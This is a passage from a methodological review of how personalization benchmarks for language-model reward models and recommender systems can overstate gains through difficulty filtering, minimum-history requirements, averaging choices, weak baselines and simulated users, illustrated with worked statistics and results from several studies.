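PersonalRewardBench's difficulty filter can also exaggerate improvements, because it selects comparisons by the judges' own mistakes. If a single judge did the filtering, only the comparisons it got wrong would remain, so it would score 0% and tossing a coin would look like a 50-point improvement. Using five judges weakens this effect, but one of them, Llama-3.3-70B, was also among the models tested. Its accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 56.7% to 62.0% with SynthesizeMe, and part of that gain might have appeared after any change that altered its answers. The filter is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since SynthesizeMe also improved accuracy in all six tests with Qwen3 models, which were not used for filtering. Three of those improvements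 were statistically significant.

The benchmark results don't describe everyday requests, which often have a right answer or a response that nearly everyone prefers. Filtering leaves only 4% of the original pairs from Chatbot Arena, where software errors are among the most common topics. To estimate the average benefit for users, a developer would also have to test the removed comparisons and weight each type of request by how often people make it.

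Ma and colleagues question whether PersonalRewardBench predicts practical value even for personal questions. They ranked six reward models by how much each improved a small chatbot's answers, then compared that ranking with the one from PersonalRewardBench. The rank correlations were only 0.03 to 0.14, compared with 0.26 and 0.37 for their own benchmark. But none of these correlations is statistically significant, which would take about 0.89 with six models. They also measured the improvement on their own benchmark's questions, which may have favored that benchmark.

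### Room for personalization

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, propose examining a dataset before deciding what its personalization gains mean. They define the room for personalization as the gap between a shared reward model's accuracy and the highest accuracy that users' own consistency allows. They look at three properties of the data:

- **Disagreement between users** is the share of comparisons on which anyone differs from the others. A comparison is highly disputed if at least 30% of users differ from the majority.
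- **Consistency within a user** is how stable a person's choices are over time and in similar situations.
- **Minority users** are those whose choices match the majority vote less than half the time.

How consistently a user answers limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. Suppose a user follows an underlying preference with probability q and otherwise chooses the opposite. Two answers to the same question then match with probability q² + (1 − q)². If they match 90% of the time, q is about 0.947, so even a perfect model of this user would predict only about 94.7% of their choices. If a shared model already predicts 85%, personalization can add less than 10 percentage points.

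Dong and colleagues compared three datasets:

| Dataset | Users | Comparisons with any disagreement | Highly disputed | Match with majority vote, by user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| TL;DR | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

The simulated users in P-SOUPS disagree on nearly every comparison because they were designed to have opposing preferences. Personal-LLM uses eight reward models as simulated users. Only TL;DR contains choices by real people, the five annotators who had judged the most summaries of Reddit posts. The simulated users are perfectly consistent by design, but nobody measured how consistent the five annotators were.

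The 50% cutoff for minority users is strict in small groups, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority. If five people toss coins, each matches the majority about 69% of the time. One simulated user in Personal-LLM matched the majority only 33% of the time. The shared reward model failed to capture this user's preferences, but a separate model trained on the user's choices did capture them.

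Personalization helped most on P-SOUPS and least on TL;DR, where nearly all methods performed about the same. Three datasets are too few to establish Dong and colleagues' conclusion that gains closely follow a dataset's room for personalization. No single measure of disagreement is enough to predict these gains. TL;DR has a larger share of highly disputed comparisons than Personal-LLM, but personalization had less effect on TL;DR.

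Training on individual users' preferences in the two simulated datasets also reduced scores on general tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%. A benchmark limited to disputed comparisons would miss much of this loss, because most of these tests have answers that few people would dispute.

Measuring disagreement between users requires several people to judge the same comparison. People on Chatbot Arena and in PRISM started their own conversations, so those datasets rarely show whether two users would disagree about the same responses. PersonalRewardBench therefore uses language models to estimate which comparisons are personal. Nvidia collected several judgments of each comparison but filtered out the disagreement before training reward models.

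## Requiring a long history from each user

PersonalRewardBench requires at least five preference pairs per person, a low minimum compared with some other personalization studies, which test only the most prolific people in a dataset.

### Why researchers set a minimum

Splitting a person's record into a history and a test takes only two ratings, but researchers usually ask for many more.

A few choices may be too little to learn a person's preferences from. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, name this as one of two main difficulties in modeling people who disagree. Like Barreto and colleagues, they learn shared features from everyone's choices, so that each person's choices only have to determine a short list of weights. If even that takes too much data, they group similar people and fit one model per group.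 Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, use learned inputs for each user seen in training and generic ones for everyone else, similar to the approach in PRISM-X. Methods like these can train on users who made only a few choices.

The other worry is that scores based on few choices are noisy. If a model predicts a share p of someone's choices correctly and the test includes n choices, the standard error of that person's score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 65% accuracy, this is about 5 percentage points with 100 test choices but 24 with four, which is too large to tell whether personalization helped that person.

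Errors in individual scores largely cancel out in an average over many people, so they are a weak reason to exclude users with short histories from that average. Suppose a model's accuracy averages 65% across people, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A test with one choice from each of 1,000 randomly drawn people has a standard error of about 1.5 points. A test with 25 choices from each of 40 people also has 1,000 choices, but its standard error is 2.2 points because it samples only 40 people.

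Noise matters more when researchers look for the people a model serves worst. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy for the lowest-scoring tenth of users. If a model were 65% accurate for everyone and each user were tested on 20 choices, chance alone would bring the average for the lowest-scoring tenth down to about 46%. Longer records make such results easier to interpret.

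### Thresholds in published studies

The history requirements vary widely, partly because the studies have different aims. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduced OPPU, which trains a small add-on module on each person's history and plugs it into a shared model. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied how a phone could transfer a user's learned preferences to a new language model. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presented a shopping benchmark built from the logs of a video platform that also sells products. Cai and colleagues developed a reward model that adapts to a new user from a few choices.

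| Study | Data | Who is in the test | People kept | Reason given with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Seven LaMP tasks | The people with the longest histories | 100 per task | People who want their own model need to contribute a lot of data |
| Chen and colleagues | LaMP product ratings | The people with the most reviews, except nine who nearly always gave five stars | 100 of 22,500 | None |
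| Chen and colleagues | LaMP movie tags | People with at least 92 films, except one with 3,190 | 19 of 50 | The excluded person was an outlier |
| Cai and colleagues | PRISM | People with at least 6 conversations | 1,287 of 1,500 | None |
| Cai and colleagues | TL;DR | Annotators with at least 50 judgments | 40 | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Shopping logs | People with at least five interactions on each of the previous 30 days and a qualifying purchase | 5,648 | To find purchases that took time and effort |

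The PRISM rule removes only 14% of participants. The remaining participants have an average of six conversations, which is also the minimum, so nearly all of them must have exactly six. Half of each person's data goes to training and half to testing.

The APeB rule requires regular use as well as heavy use. Someone who reaches five interactions on 95% of days, with each day independent of the others, has a 21% chance of doing so for 30 days in a row. Users must then search at least twice, look at ten or more products, videos or livestreams, and buy something within 30 minutes of the first search. They must also have viewed at least nine other products of the same type without buying them.

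These requirements suit the benchmark's purpose of testing whether a model can pick out the item someone bought from close alternatives. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it focuses on active shoppers who explore a lot. They found that models did about as well for the tenth of users with the shortest histories as for the tenth with the longest (23.4% vs. 23.6% correct). But all of these users had passed the daily rule, which requires at least 150 interactions in a month, so the result is not evidence about light users.

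Tan and colleagues explain most clearly why they require long histories. They argue that users need to contribute extensive histories because each OPPU module learns from one person's data. People with hundreds of items are a legitimate target population, but the choice fits poorly with a title about democratizing language models. Tan and colleagues also examine users at different activity levels, but their main results cover only the 100 most active people in each task, while everyone else's data trained the shared model.

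### Fifty people behind a benchmark

Each LaMP entry consists of a question and a history of items from the same person. In movie tagging, the question is which of 15 tags someone would give a film, and the history contains films they have already tagged. In OPPU's tests, the average history ranged from 56 items in movie tagging to 960 in product rating.

Because several entries can come from one person, Chen and colleagues merged entries whose histories had more than half their items in common. This left only 50 people in the movie-tagging task. Twenty of them had tagged at least 92 films each, and the other 30 had tagged 1,013 between them. One person had tagged 3,190 films, which was 47% of the total and 56% of the test items for the 20 most active people. More than a third of that person's films had the same tag.

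The merging rule is an educated guess, since two people might tag many of the same films. If it is roughly right, it casts doubt on earlier user counts, because Tan and colleagues treated each entry as a separate user, according to Chen and colleagues. Unless the two studies' versions of the data differ substantially, the 100 users in OPPU's movie-tagging test can't all be different people. Some might also have other entries that were used to train the shared model, so the test might not be fully separate from the training data.

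Product rating, by contrast, has plenty of people with enough reviews for both a history and a test, since 22,375 of the 22,500 have at least 60. Chen and colleagues selected 100 people with between 850 and 1,010 reviews each. Training separate models for each person takes a lot of compute, which may limit a study to 100 people, but 100 people chosen at random would have needed no more compute than the 100 with the most reviews.

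The nine prolific reviewers who were excluded had each given five stars at least 92% of the time. A model can predict most of their ratings by always answering "five", so their ratings are a poor test of whether it has kept finer preferences. An estimate of the average benefit to customers should still include people like them.

### Averaging over people or over items

When some records are much longer than others, the result depends on how researchers average it. Let a_i be the accuracy for person i, n_i the number of test items from that person, and U the number of people. The two usual averages are

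average over people = (1/U) Σ a_i

average over items = Σ n_i a_i / Σ n_i

The average over items minus the average over people equals Cov(n, a) divided by the average of n, where n is a person's number of items and a is their accuracy. This is the earlier identity for selection bias, with n in place of S. The average over items is therefore higher when accuracy is higher for people with long records.

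Chen and colleagues average over people so that a few long histories don't dominate. Adding back the person they excluded, who has 3,190 films, would change their main results by at most 0.1 points, but an average over items would give that person more than half the weight. In one of the three model upgrades they tested, their method raised accuracy by an average of 0.6 points for the other 19 people and lowered it by 2.4 points for the excluded person. This is a gain of about 0.5 points when averaged over all 20 people, but a loss of about 1.1 points when averaged over items, assuming the gain for the other 19 is about the same either way. Both figures are small enough to be noise, but a reader would draw opposite conclusions from them.

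Averaging over people also makes it clearer how little evidence a small group provides. Cai and colleagues kept 40 TL;DR annotators, who each supplied about 3,750 judgments, roughly half of them for testing. If those 75,000 or so test judgments were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.3 points. The researchers repeatedly split the annotators into random halves. An existing reward model, not trained on these annotators, averaged 64.4% on one half, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points across splits. With random halves, that standard deviation also approximates the standard error for all 40 annotators, if they are a random sample of a larger workforce. This makes the margin of error about 1.4 points, four times as large. Comparisons between methods can be more precise because every method is tested on the same people.

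Neither kind of average accounts for people below the minimum, who have a weight of zero in both.

### Light and heavy users of a real chatbot

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) analyzed English-interface conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. They left out anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so that most of the people they studied would be new. They measured activity by the number of days a person used the chatbot.

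Most people used it on only a few days, and a small number used it on many. The distribution follows a power law with an exponential cutoff, so the share of people active on k days is proportional to

k^(−α) · e^(−k/c)

where α sets how quickly the share falls and c sets where very high activity becomes rarer still. For illustration, suppose α is 2 and there is no cutoff. Over the 183 days of the study, 61% of people would use the chatbot on a single day and 5.5% would use it on more than ten. That 5.5% would account for about half of all days of use. A benchmark that required more than ten active days would exclude nearly everyone while still covering much of the chatbot's activity.

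To compare people across this range, Hicke and Tomlinson sampled about 250 users for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and about 250 with 50 or more, 11,905 in total. The table compares the conversation topics of users active on 1 to 10 days with those of users active on at least 26.

| Topic | Light users (1–10 days) | Heavy users (26+ days) |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% |
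| Professional and academic writing | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% |

Heavy users also held more conversations a day, sent more messages in each one and wrote longer sentences. A test limited to them would contain too much code and too few questions about broken laptops and holidays.

GPT-4o-mini labeled heavy users' tasks as completed more often, by 19 percentage points for summarization. This label is hard to interpret. When Hicke and Tomlinson labeled a set of conversations themselves, they agreed with each other only 62% of the time. Many of the conversations the model labeled incomplete had no concrete task. In some, for example, the user only said "Hi". Heavy users' tasks may therefore be labeled complete more often because their requests are more specific, not because the chatbot serves them better.

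### Different from the start

Hicke and Tomlinson found little evidence that heavy users had learned to write this way through practice. They divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first with the last. Sentence length rose by 6–10% and task completion by 0–2%. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large, and they were already present in the first quarter. This suggests that researchers can't treat the start of a heavy user's record as a stand-in for a light user.

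This comparison also needed a minimum history, so Hicke and Tomlinson dropped people active on fewer than four days, who wouldn't have a day in each quarter. For heavy users, the first quarter could be long enough to hide rapid learning at the beginning. It covers ten days for someone active on 40. They cite other research which found that people form their ways of phrasing requests within their first three to five conversations.

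Someone who joined in late September, shortly before the study ended, had little time to become a heavy user, so the light group includes some newcomers who may have gone on to use the chatbot often. People who joined later tended to behave more like heavy users from the start, so counting them as light users should narrow the measured gap between the groups, and the real difference may be larger.

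These findings are a problem for experiments that imitate light users by shortening long records. To simulate scarce feedback, Cai and colleagues gave their model only 50 judgments from each unseen TL;DR annotator. This shows how well the method works with little data from a prolific annotator. Someone who would have stopped after 50 judgments might have different preferences, and the dataset contained no one with fewer than 50.

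A dataset can favor heavy users even if it doesn't require a minimum history. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who shared their data in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a site popular with AI developers. Hicke and Tomlinson compared its mix of topics with Bing Copilot's and found it closer to that of heavy Copilot users (a distance of 0.19, where zero means identical) than to that of light ones (0.28). Even among WildChat's light users, 14.5% of conversations were about programming, nearly three times the share among light Copilot users. Removing a history requirement from a benchmark based on WildChat would therefore not make its users typical.

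Both sets of conversations are from 2024 or earlier, and people may use newer chatbots differently. Hicke and Tomlinson had to identify WildChat users by hashed IP addresses, which can split one person into several or combine several people into one. This makes comparisons between WildChat's light and heavy users less reliable, but it doesn't affect the comparison between WildChat's overall mix of topics and Copilot's.

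### Prolific writers and paid annotators

Some people with long records are not users of the system. The "users" in TL;DR are annotators whose job was to compare summaries of Reddit posts. At a minute per judgment, the average annotator's 3,750 judgments would take more than 60 hours. The number of judgments an annotator supplies depends largely on the hours they work and how they are paid, as with the Mechanical Turk workers who supplied most of Anthropic's comparisons. That number is weak evidence of how much they would use a summarizing tool or benefit from a personalized one.

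LaMP's reviewers and film taggers are closer to customers, because their histories record their own opinions and writing. But they weren't asking an AI model for anything, and the news headline writers were presumably doing their jobs. Among the datasets in the table, APeB comes closest to recording customers' own choices, since its users searched for and bought products.

Annotators may also be easier to predict than customers. Someone who compares thousands of summaries under the same instructions could settle into fixed habits, such as always choosing the more detailed one. A model could learn such a habit from a few dozen examples. Customers with varied requests may be less consistent, so a model could learn less about them from the same number of examples. Dong and colleagues didn't measure the annotators' consistency, so their study can't show whether this happened in TL;DR.

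## What happens to measured gains when light users are included

The studies in the last section can't show how well their methods would have worked for the people they left out. Researchers who study recommender systems, which suggest films, products or places, have tested the effect of filtering more directly by running the same algorithms with and without it.

Beel and Brunel tested the effect of including light users in *Data Pruning in Recommender Systems Research* (2019). According to Winter's *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (2025), they ran six algorithms on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, first with everyone and then with only people who had at least 20 ratings. This filter removed 42% of people but only about 5% of ratings, and the algorithms' predictions became more accurate. Because Beel and Brunel filtered both the training and the test data, the result doesn't show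 whether accuracy rose because of the change in training data or the change in test data.

Winter's bachelor's thesis, supervised by Beel, extends the test to five datasets and eleven algorithms. For the four datasets with star ratings, Winter counted only ratings of four or five stars as interactions. The fifth, Gowalla, records places people visited. Winter then drew a random sample of 3 million interactions from each dataset and applied minimums of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 interactions per person.

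| Dataset | People kept, minimum 5 | People kept, minimum 20 | People kept, minimum 100 | Interactions kept, minimum 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | 75% | 35% | 5% | 83% |
| MovieLens | 50% | 15% | under 1% | 61% |
| Amazon CDs | 28% | 7% | 1.1% | 60% |
| Amazon toys | 25% | 7% | 1.0% | 61% |
| Yelp | 14% | 1.9% | 0.12% | 27% |

Some of these losses are larger than the same minimum would cause in the full datasets. The sample contains only about 9% of the original MovieLens ratings, so a user with 20 interactions in the sample had typically rated more than 200 films. This probably explains why a minimum of 20 removed 85% of MovieLens users here, compared with 42% in the earlier study.

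### Higher scores on filtered data

Winter scored each algorithm by nDCG@10, which compares ten recommendations with items held back from a person's record. The score is 1 if the held-back items fill the top of the list and 0 if none of them appears.

At the strictest minimum, Winter trained and tested only on people with at least 100 interactions. User KNN, which recommends what similar people chose, scored 70% higher than it did with everyone included. Implicit MF, which describes each person and item with a short list of numbers, scored 96% higher. A list of the most popular items, the same for everyone, scored only 29% higher, so the measured benefit of personalization also grew.

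Part of this increase comes from the number of test items per person, which is unrelated to how well an algorithm predicts preferences. Winter held back a fifth of each person's interactions, so the algorithm has one item to find for a person with five interactions and 20 for a person with 100. Even a random list of ten would have an expected score more than four times as high for the second person. Winter's random recommender scored higher at the stricter minimums, although its scores stayed close to zero.

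Not every algorithm benefited. DiffRec, a neural-network method, scored 25% higher with a minimum of 5 but 80% lower with a minimum of 100. It may have needed the training data that the filter removed.

The minimums of 5 and 10, which are common in this field, made much less difference to the older algorithms. User KNN's average score fell by 3% with a minimum of 5 and by 5% with a minimum of 10, while Implicit MF's changed by less than 3%. These small changes could be the net result of two opposing effects, since the filter makes the test easier but also leaves less training data. Still, they show that filtering can remove most of the people in a dataset without raising scores much.

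The top-ranked algorithm also depended on the minimum. On MovieLens, an algorithm based on similar items ranked first with minimums of 5, 10 and 20, the list of popular items with a minimum of 50, and a neural network called DMF with a minimum of 100. Winter used default settings and a single split of the data, so some of the smaller changes in rank may be chance.

### Testing on people the filter removed

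In a second experiment, Winter kept the filtered training data but drew the test items from the unfiltered data. Four of the older algorithms, including User KNN and Implicit MF, scored 95% lower on average than on the filtered tests. User KNN had ranked first on three datasets at every minimum, but now came sixth or lower in 12 of 25 combinations of dataset and minimum. Winter concludes that filtered tests had inflated the older algorithms' scores, and that newer algorithms cope better with people with short records.

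Differences in software could instead explain much of this result. The four algorithms whose scores collapsed all ran in a library called LensKit, while the three whose scores often rose (BPR, DiffRec and SimpleX) ran in RecBole. BPR is one of the older algorithms, yet its average score more than doubled. The two libraries may handle people who are missing from the training data differently. For example, one might return an empty list while the other guesses.

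SimpleX's scores are also hard to believe. Its average rose nearly fourteenfold, from roughly 0.008 to 0.117, when the test added people who were absent from its training data. If light users are harder to serve, the average should have fallen.

The experiment also combines two effects of the filter. Light users were missing from the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how well an algorithm trained on everyone would serve them. To separate the effects, researchers would need to train one model on everyone and score light and heavy users separately. The thesis is good evidence that a strict minimum changes scores and rankings, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much a filtered test exaggerates an algorithm's value to all users.

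### Language models tested on different people

*Personalized Pieces* (Tan, Liu and Jiang, 2024) compares light and heavy users of personalized language models. Its method, Per-Pcs, builds a module for a new user from parts of modules already trained for other people. By default, it takes these parts from 50 people, the most active person in each of 50 groups of users with similar histories.

One study tested two personalization methods, Per-Pcs and OPPU, on movie tagging and news headlines, using ten people from each range of history lengths. Both methods, including OPPU, which trains a separate module for each person, beat a non-personalized model at almost every history length. Per-Pcs did relatively well for people with fewer than 20 items in their history, perhaps because it could borrow from people with longer histories.

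This is the right kind of comparison for testing a minimum-history requirement, because the ranges contain different people as well as records of different lengths. But ten people per range is very few. If the gain varied between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error for each range would be 4.7 points, enough to hide a substantial difference between light and heavy users.

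Two studies allow a rougher comparison because they ran OPPU on the same underlying model, Llama-2-7B, but tested different people. Tan, Liu and Jiang tested 100 people chosen at random from those they hadn't used for training. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) followed OPPU's original practice of testing the people with the longest histories. The table shows OPPU's improvement over a model with no user history.

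| Task | Measure | Gain for randomly chosen people | Gain for people with the longest histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie tagging | Accuracy | 12.3 points | 14.9 points |
| News headlines | ROUGE-1 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Scholarly titles | ROUGE-1 | 0.005 | 0.058 |
| Tweet paraphrasing | ROUGE-1 | 0.013 | 0.044 |
| Product ratings | Reduction in average error | 0.383 stars | 0.040 stars |

The gain was larger for heavy users on four of the five tasks. The product-rating result probably reflects a weak baseline in the first study, where the model without history was off by 0.645 stars on average. Adding randomly chosen records to its prompt, a setup the researchers count as non-personalized, cut the error to 0.336 stars.

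We can't attribute these differences entirely to the choice of users, because the two teams trained their shared models on different data, and Sui and colleagues had only 107 test items for scholarly titles and 109 for tweets. Still, we would expect this pattern if tests on heavy users overstate OPPU's average gain.

### Shortening the same people's histories

Other recent studies shorten the histories of a fixed group of people. This shows how much data a method needs, but it doesn't test the effect of the filter, because people with too little data to pass it are still missing. Hicke and Tomlinson's results suggest that heavy users' early records can't substitute for those of light users.

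Sui and colleagues ran this kind of test on their own method, LINEUP, which learns a shared set of adjustments from many people and combines them according to a user's history. It then fits only eight numbers for each new user. They used news categorization data from 49 people, who had an average of 220 records each. They gave each method only a person's earliest records and kept the test questions the same.

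The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy compared with a non-personalized model that scored 78.3%. PerFit adjusts the model's internal representations for each user, and retrieval adds the most relevant past record to the prompt.

| Method | 1 record | 32 records | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerFit | −10.4 | −5.9 | +3.5 |
| Retrieval | −3.3 | +0.5 | +3.4 |
| OPPU | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
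| LINEUP | +2.3 | +3.0 | +3.9 |

PerFit looks almost as good as LINEUP and clearly better than OPPU when users have full histories, but it is far worse than no personalization when they have only one record. A developer who chose PerFit based on the full-history results could make answers worse for most newcomers. Using the non-personalized model until a user has enough history could avoid this, but the developer would need results at several history lengths to know when to switch.

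Headline generation showed no such reversal. With a single record, all the personalized methods beat the non-personalized model, and OPPU achieved 0.029 of its 0.030 gain in ROUGE-1. One headline can't reveal much about a person's style, so most of that gain may come from something simpler, such as additional training on writing headlines.

*PersonaFactor* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also varied the number of history items, apparently for the same people. Its method selects from 13 general considerations, such as how much complexity a user can handle, and tells the model which ones to look for in the user's history. On personalized question answering, with a language model as the judge, scores rose quickly with the first few items and then leveled off, with some small dips. The method's advantage over ordinary retrieval was clearest when the model had few items, so a comparison limited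 to long histories would understate it.

### Gains that depend on the comparison

A study can also exaggerate the benefit of personalization through its choice of baseline. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, using LaMP's older news task, in which a model assigns each article to one of 15 categories. They tested the model on 1,605 articles from 323 people and gave it six earlier articles from each person.

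| What the model used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The person's own history | 79.4% |
| A similar person's history | 75.8% |
| A random person's history | 69.2% |
| No history, removed only for the test | 74.5% |
| No history, in a separate model trained without it | 77.1% |

Using the person's own history improved accuracy by 2.3 points over the model trained without history, with gains between 2.1 and 2.6 points across the three training runs. When the researchers removed the history only for the test, the gain appeared to be 4.8 points, with a 95% interval of 3.4 to 6.3. The first comparison is better for deciding whether to use histories at all, because a model trained to rely on a history can do badly without one, even when a model trained without histories could do better.

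Swapping in a random person's history exaggerates the benefit even more. Accuracy fell by 10.1 points, largely because the new history covered the wrong topics. When the model received only the category labels of the six articles, the gap between a person's own labels and a random person's was still 8.7 points. Artificial histories built from other people's articles, but matched to each person's categories and the general content of their articles, came within 0.9 points of the person's own history.

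The benefit also depended on whether the six articles in a person's history covered the category of the article being tested. Compared with removing the history for the test, keeping it raised accuracy by 9.7 points when the category was covered and lowered it by 0.7 points when it wasn't. A light user with only one or two records would usually cover fewer categories, and so would probably gain less.

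### Seen and unseen users

Nearly all the people in that test had also contributed training data. To test whether this mattered, Romanova and colleagues divided the 323 people into two groups, trained models on each group separately and tested them on both. The table shows how much more accurate the models were with a person's own history, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Own history compared with | Seen users | Unseen users |
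|---|---|---|
| A similar user's history | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| A random user's history | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
| No history, removed only for the test | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |

For unseen users, the experiment found no clear advantage to using their own history over a similar user's. But the intervals for seen and unseen users overlap, and the researchers don't give an interval for the difference between the two groups. They also didn't train separate models without history for these groups. If removing history only for the test exaggerated the benefit here too, the 0.8-point gain for unseen users is too high.

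The difference may arise partly because a model can use a history to recognize someone. If it has learned from training that a certain person usually writes about politics, it needs the history only to identify that person. In another experiment, Romanova and colleagues trained models after permanently replacing each person's history with that of a particular similar user. Accuracy was 78.9%, almost as high as with people's own histories, but it fell to 76.1% when these models were given the people's own histories instead. The models may have learned to recognize the replacement histories, although they could also have learned which categories those histories suggested.

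Every history in this experiment had six items, so the experiment doesn't compare light and heavy users. It is still relevant to minimum-history rules because a newcomer to a real service is usually a light user whose data wasn't used in training. A benchmark that tests only people who have long records and also supplied training data can exaggerate the gain for both reasons.

The news task was also the only one of five LaMP tasks on which these models clearly benefited from a person's own history. On the other four, using a random person's history instead changed the scores about as much as repeating the training did. In a small movie-tagging test with unseen users and one training run, accuracy was 50.0% with people's own histories and 50.1% with similar users' histories.

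Results for individual users need even more caution because, with about five test articles per person, their scores were very noisy. The tenth of users with the largest changes appeared to account for 51% of the total effect of replacing each user's history with a random person's. But the effect was just as concentrated in a simulation where all users had the same expected benefit, so the 51% figure does not show that personalization matters to only a few people.

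### Deployed recommenders

Experiments in deployed systems suggest that light users can greatly affect the total gain. In a news service, click rates rose by 9% among low-activity users, 12% among medium-activity users and 21% among high-activity users. In a large video recommender, by contrast, most of the improvement came from casual users.

These findings are compatible because a group's contribution depends on its size as well as its gain. Suppose that low-activity readers accounted for 70% of the news service's clicks before the change, medium-activity readers for 20% and high-activity readers for 10%. If everyone saw as many articles as before, total clicks would rise by 10.8%, and low-activity readers would supply 58% of the increase. A test limited to high-activity readers would show a gain of 21%, about twice the gain across all readers.

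The direction of the bias therefore depends on the method. Testing only heavy users overstates the gains from a method like PerFit, which worsened results on the news task when histories were short. It can understate the gains from methods like Per-Pcs, which borrow from other users when a user's own history is short. A developer can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every heavy-user result, because that amount could be too small for one method and shift another's result in the wrong direction.

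## Simulated profiles and participants who return

Simulated users seem to offer a way to include the people these tests leave out. A developer can create one with any background or length of history and ask it about the same responses as often as necessary. Real participants cost more, and many do not return.

Researchers now rely heavily on simulation. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 personalization papers from the 2025 meeting of ACL, a leading conference on language technology. Eighteen used synthetic user data and 17 used language models as judges, but only two ran studies with real end users. Simulated populations are also selected, because researchers decide who is in them and what to ask them.

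### Role-playing PRISM's participants

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, needed simulated users because of a gap in PRISM. Like Barreto and colleagues, they learn shared features from many people's choices and then estimate a new user's weights, here from 10 to 20 answers. To learn the features, their method needs several people's judgments of the same pair of responses, but PRISM's participants each wrote their own prompts. The researchers therefore created new choices:

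1. They took the descriptions that PRISM's 1,500 participants had given of themselves, including their age, religion, values and instructions for an AI model.
2. They kept 2,262 PRISM prompts that they considered inherently controversial.
3. For each prompt, they took an existing response and drew a participant at random. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, revised the response to suit that person.
4. They drew 50 participants for each pair of responses, and GPT-4o chose between the two as each participant would. It saw the pair in both orders, to limit any bias toward one position.

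This produced about 110,000 choices. The descriptions came from real people, but GPT-4o made the choices. The researchers told it to consider only which response was better for the user, not which was better in general.

With five answers from each simulated user, the method's responses beat non-personalized ones in 76.7% of comparisons. Responses that followed participants' own written instructions won 61.9%. A language model judged both sets of comparisons.

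Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the method on 28 volunteers (25, according to their appendix), all graduate students or postdocs at Harvard or MIT, mostly in science and engineering. For this test, the method had learned its features from 84 simulated users, each defined by two traits such as "concise" and "formal". It learned each volunteer's weights from 15 choices. In 15 further comparisons, volunteers preferred its responses to GPT-4o's defaults 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57% to 77%.

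This is evidence that features learned from simulated users can help some people. But the personalized response was always a revision of the default one, and volunteers never saw a revision chosen for someone else. Some of the 67% may therefore reflect a general preference for revised answers.

### Who gets into a simulated population

Shenfeld and colleagues borrowed their role-playing procedure from *PERSONA* (2024), for which Castricato, Lile and colleagues built 1,586 profiles to resemble the US population. Castricato, Lile and colleagues started with records from a census survey and used GPT-4 to filter out about 8.5% of the resulting profiles as inconsistent. They then added personality scores, values and quirks, and used GPT-4 to write the open-ended parts, such as the person's lifestyle. They also kept only 3,868 of PRISM's 8,011 opening prompts, dropping any that were very short,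 lacked a question mark or were labeled uncontroversial by GPT-4.

To make each preference pair, GPT-4 answered a prompt without seeing a profile, then rewrote the answer to suit one. The researchers assumed that the simulated person would prefer the rewritten answer. When they had a role-playing model choose between the two, it picked the rewritten answer 96% of the time, so the dataset's labels differ from the model's choices in the other 4% of cases.

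The rejected profiles may include unusual but real combinations of traits. On its own, this filter can't change an average much. If the rejected 8.5% differed from the rest by 40 percentage points on some question, removing them would move the average by 3.4 points.

Simulating users whose choices follow their descriptions could have a much larger effect. In a hypothetical example, 100 people say they like short answers and 100 say they like long ones, but only 60 in each group choose accordingly. A model that ignores the descriptions predicts 50% of choices correctly, and one that follows them predicts 60%, a gain of 10 points. If simulated users follow their descriptions 95% of the time, the measured gain rises to 45 points, because only about 5 people in each group contradict their description instead of 40.

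Castricato and colleagues checked their simulated users against people. They asked 80 Prolific workers to imitate 20 of the profiles and found substantial agreement with GPT-4, with a kappa mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. This shows that people and GPT-4 draw similar conclusions from a description, but not that someone who fits the description would make the same choices, because the workers and GPT-4 could share the same stereotypes.

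Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, rejected role-playing as a way to simulate users because it made them too similar. When they asked a reward model to judge eight good responses to each prompt as 500 different personas, one response won a majority of the votes on nearly 90% of prompts. Role-players may follow their descriptions closely when the responses differ on a described trait, as in PERSONA, but mostly agree with each other when the responses don't.

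PersonalLLM's users are weighted mixtures of ten existing reward models:

R_i(x, y) = w_i1·RM_1(x, y) + … + w_i10·RM_10(x, y)

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random positive numbers that add up to 1. One setting controls how varied the users are. At low values, nearly every user copies one of the ten models, and at high values all users resemble the average. With the settings Zollo and colleagues used, most users preferred the same response on only about half the prompts.

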